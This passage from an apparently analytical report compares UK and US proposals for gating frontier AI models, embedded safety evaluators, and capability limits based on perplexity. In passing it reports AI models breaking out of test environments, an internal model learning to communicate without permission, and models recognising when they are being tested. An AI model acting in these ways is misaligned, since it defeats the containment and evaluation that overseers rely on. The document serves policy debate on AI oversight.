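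The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee does not expect any one measure to be enough. Besides targeted rules, it suggests a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A duty to prevent harm would apply throughout a model's life without requiring anyone's approval at a particular moment. It would be easier to adapt than a list of gates, but a court might not decide what the duty meant until after the harm had happened.

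On November 30, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles that are similar to many of the committee's. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) lists them as human control, transparency, independent verification, and AI for good. They include the ability to intervene when AI goes wrong, but Burnham presented them as the start of a conversation and did not say who could stop a model.

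### Three American bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before the US Congress. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
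| Who could say no | The government, whose approval a company needs before release | The government, if it finds a model dangerous | The Commerce Secretary, who could block a release |
| What the company must satisfy | The conditions for approval | No binding federal safety standards | Safety standards set by the government |
| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the government requires them |

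The MONITOR Act comes closest to a nuclear-style hard gate, because a model would stay off the market if the government did not respond. Hashim and colleagues say it would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. It would require developers to get a regulator's consent rather than just notify it. But the requirement applies to release, so the Act would strengthen the existing gate and do less about internal use.

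Two Republicans introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, with the Democrat Lori Trahan among the original cosponsors. The original bill required independent audits, incident reports and published information about models, and set stricter duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its lead sponsor, Jay Obernolte, has not formally signed on to Trahan's revised version. Of the three proposals, this one leaves developers the most freedom. But without binding standards, an official who wanted to block a model would have to argue from scratch that it was too dangerous.

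The SAFE AI Act addresses the most gaps. Government evaluators would test models before both internal and external deployment, which is close to what a coalition of advocacy groups requested in September in a letter published by ARI (2026). The coalition also wanted the government, not the companies, to set the standards. As Hashim and colleagues describe the act, the secretary's blocking power applies to release, so internal use would have a hard gate only if the government's standards or emergency powers also covered it.

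Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, points out that companies write their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the emergency power is for serious and immediate dangers. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would give a company a financial reason to contain its agents at every stage, whether or not anyone reviewed them.

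The main objection to the bill is its timing. The emergency power would begin almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. At METR's reported pace, the task length of leading models could double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A regulator that began sooner would have fewer trained evaluators, so the delay is partly necessary to do the job properly.

A law could also weaken the gate at release. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the bill would make it legally harder than it is today to block the release of a dangerous model. He also considers it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might prevent stricter rules later.

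### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September post committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, such as the METR staff who began working there in October. The idea spread quickly. Adam Schiff, the senator behind the MONITOR Act, called it one of the most promising suggestions and said a law would have to require it of all companies (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). Burnham's principle of independent verification also mentions experts who might work inside the laboratories. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

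Embedded evaluators could give outsiders the knowledge they lack about internal models. They could watch a training run as it changes, without waiting for a report, and give the people deciding at a later gate evidence that the developer had not selected. But they cannot stop anything unless a law or contract gives them that power. The SAFE AI Act would go further by pairing government evaluators with an official who can block a release.

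Critics worry about how independent such evaluators would be. When Burnham announced his principles, Byrne, who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, reminded him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also come to share their assumptions, and the two groups would then be more likely to make the same mistakes. Rotating the evaluators would help, but some of the knowledge they had built up would be lost.

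Constantin objects that much of what Amodei described, including adversarial testing and incident reporting, has been law in the EU since August 2025. This only partly rebuts Amodei, because those rules do not place outsiders permanently inside a company. The European AI Office is now exploring that step through a workshop on embedded evaluations of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The workshop gives nobody the power to refuse deployment, but the Commission can already demand employee-level access when it evaluates a model. Permanent evaluators could tell the Commission when to demand that access.

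### Limits on capability

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of gate. Under their plan, AI laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and revise them over time. To go beyond a limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

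The plan would cover a case that a release gate misses, in which a company reaches the limit with a model it never intended to sell. It is less clear who could stop a company at the limit. If the laboratories police one another, each has a reason to accept a rival's weak safeguards in return for the same favour. Companies that discuss such limits may also break competition law, which is why Amodei asked the US government for an exemption. The SAFE AI Act would avoid both problems by letting the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require limits on the growth of capabilities.

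OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives N successive tokens the probabilities p₁ to p_N, its perplexity is:

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better model that gives it one in five has a perplexity of 5. Developers can calculate perplexity with little computation during pretraining, long before a model is ready for release, so a limit on it could stop a run early.

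Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. For example, a developer could leave one kind of text out of the training data, and the model would score worse on perplexity without losing many useful skills.

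Kaplan also warned that the limit would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. This objection is serious because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. A company that had reached the perplexity limit could keep making its agents stronger with the method through which OpenAI's internal model had learned to communicate without permission. A workable limit would need to include tests of what agents can do, even though such tests quickly become too easy and a model may recognise that it is being tested.
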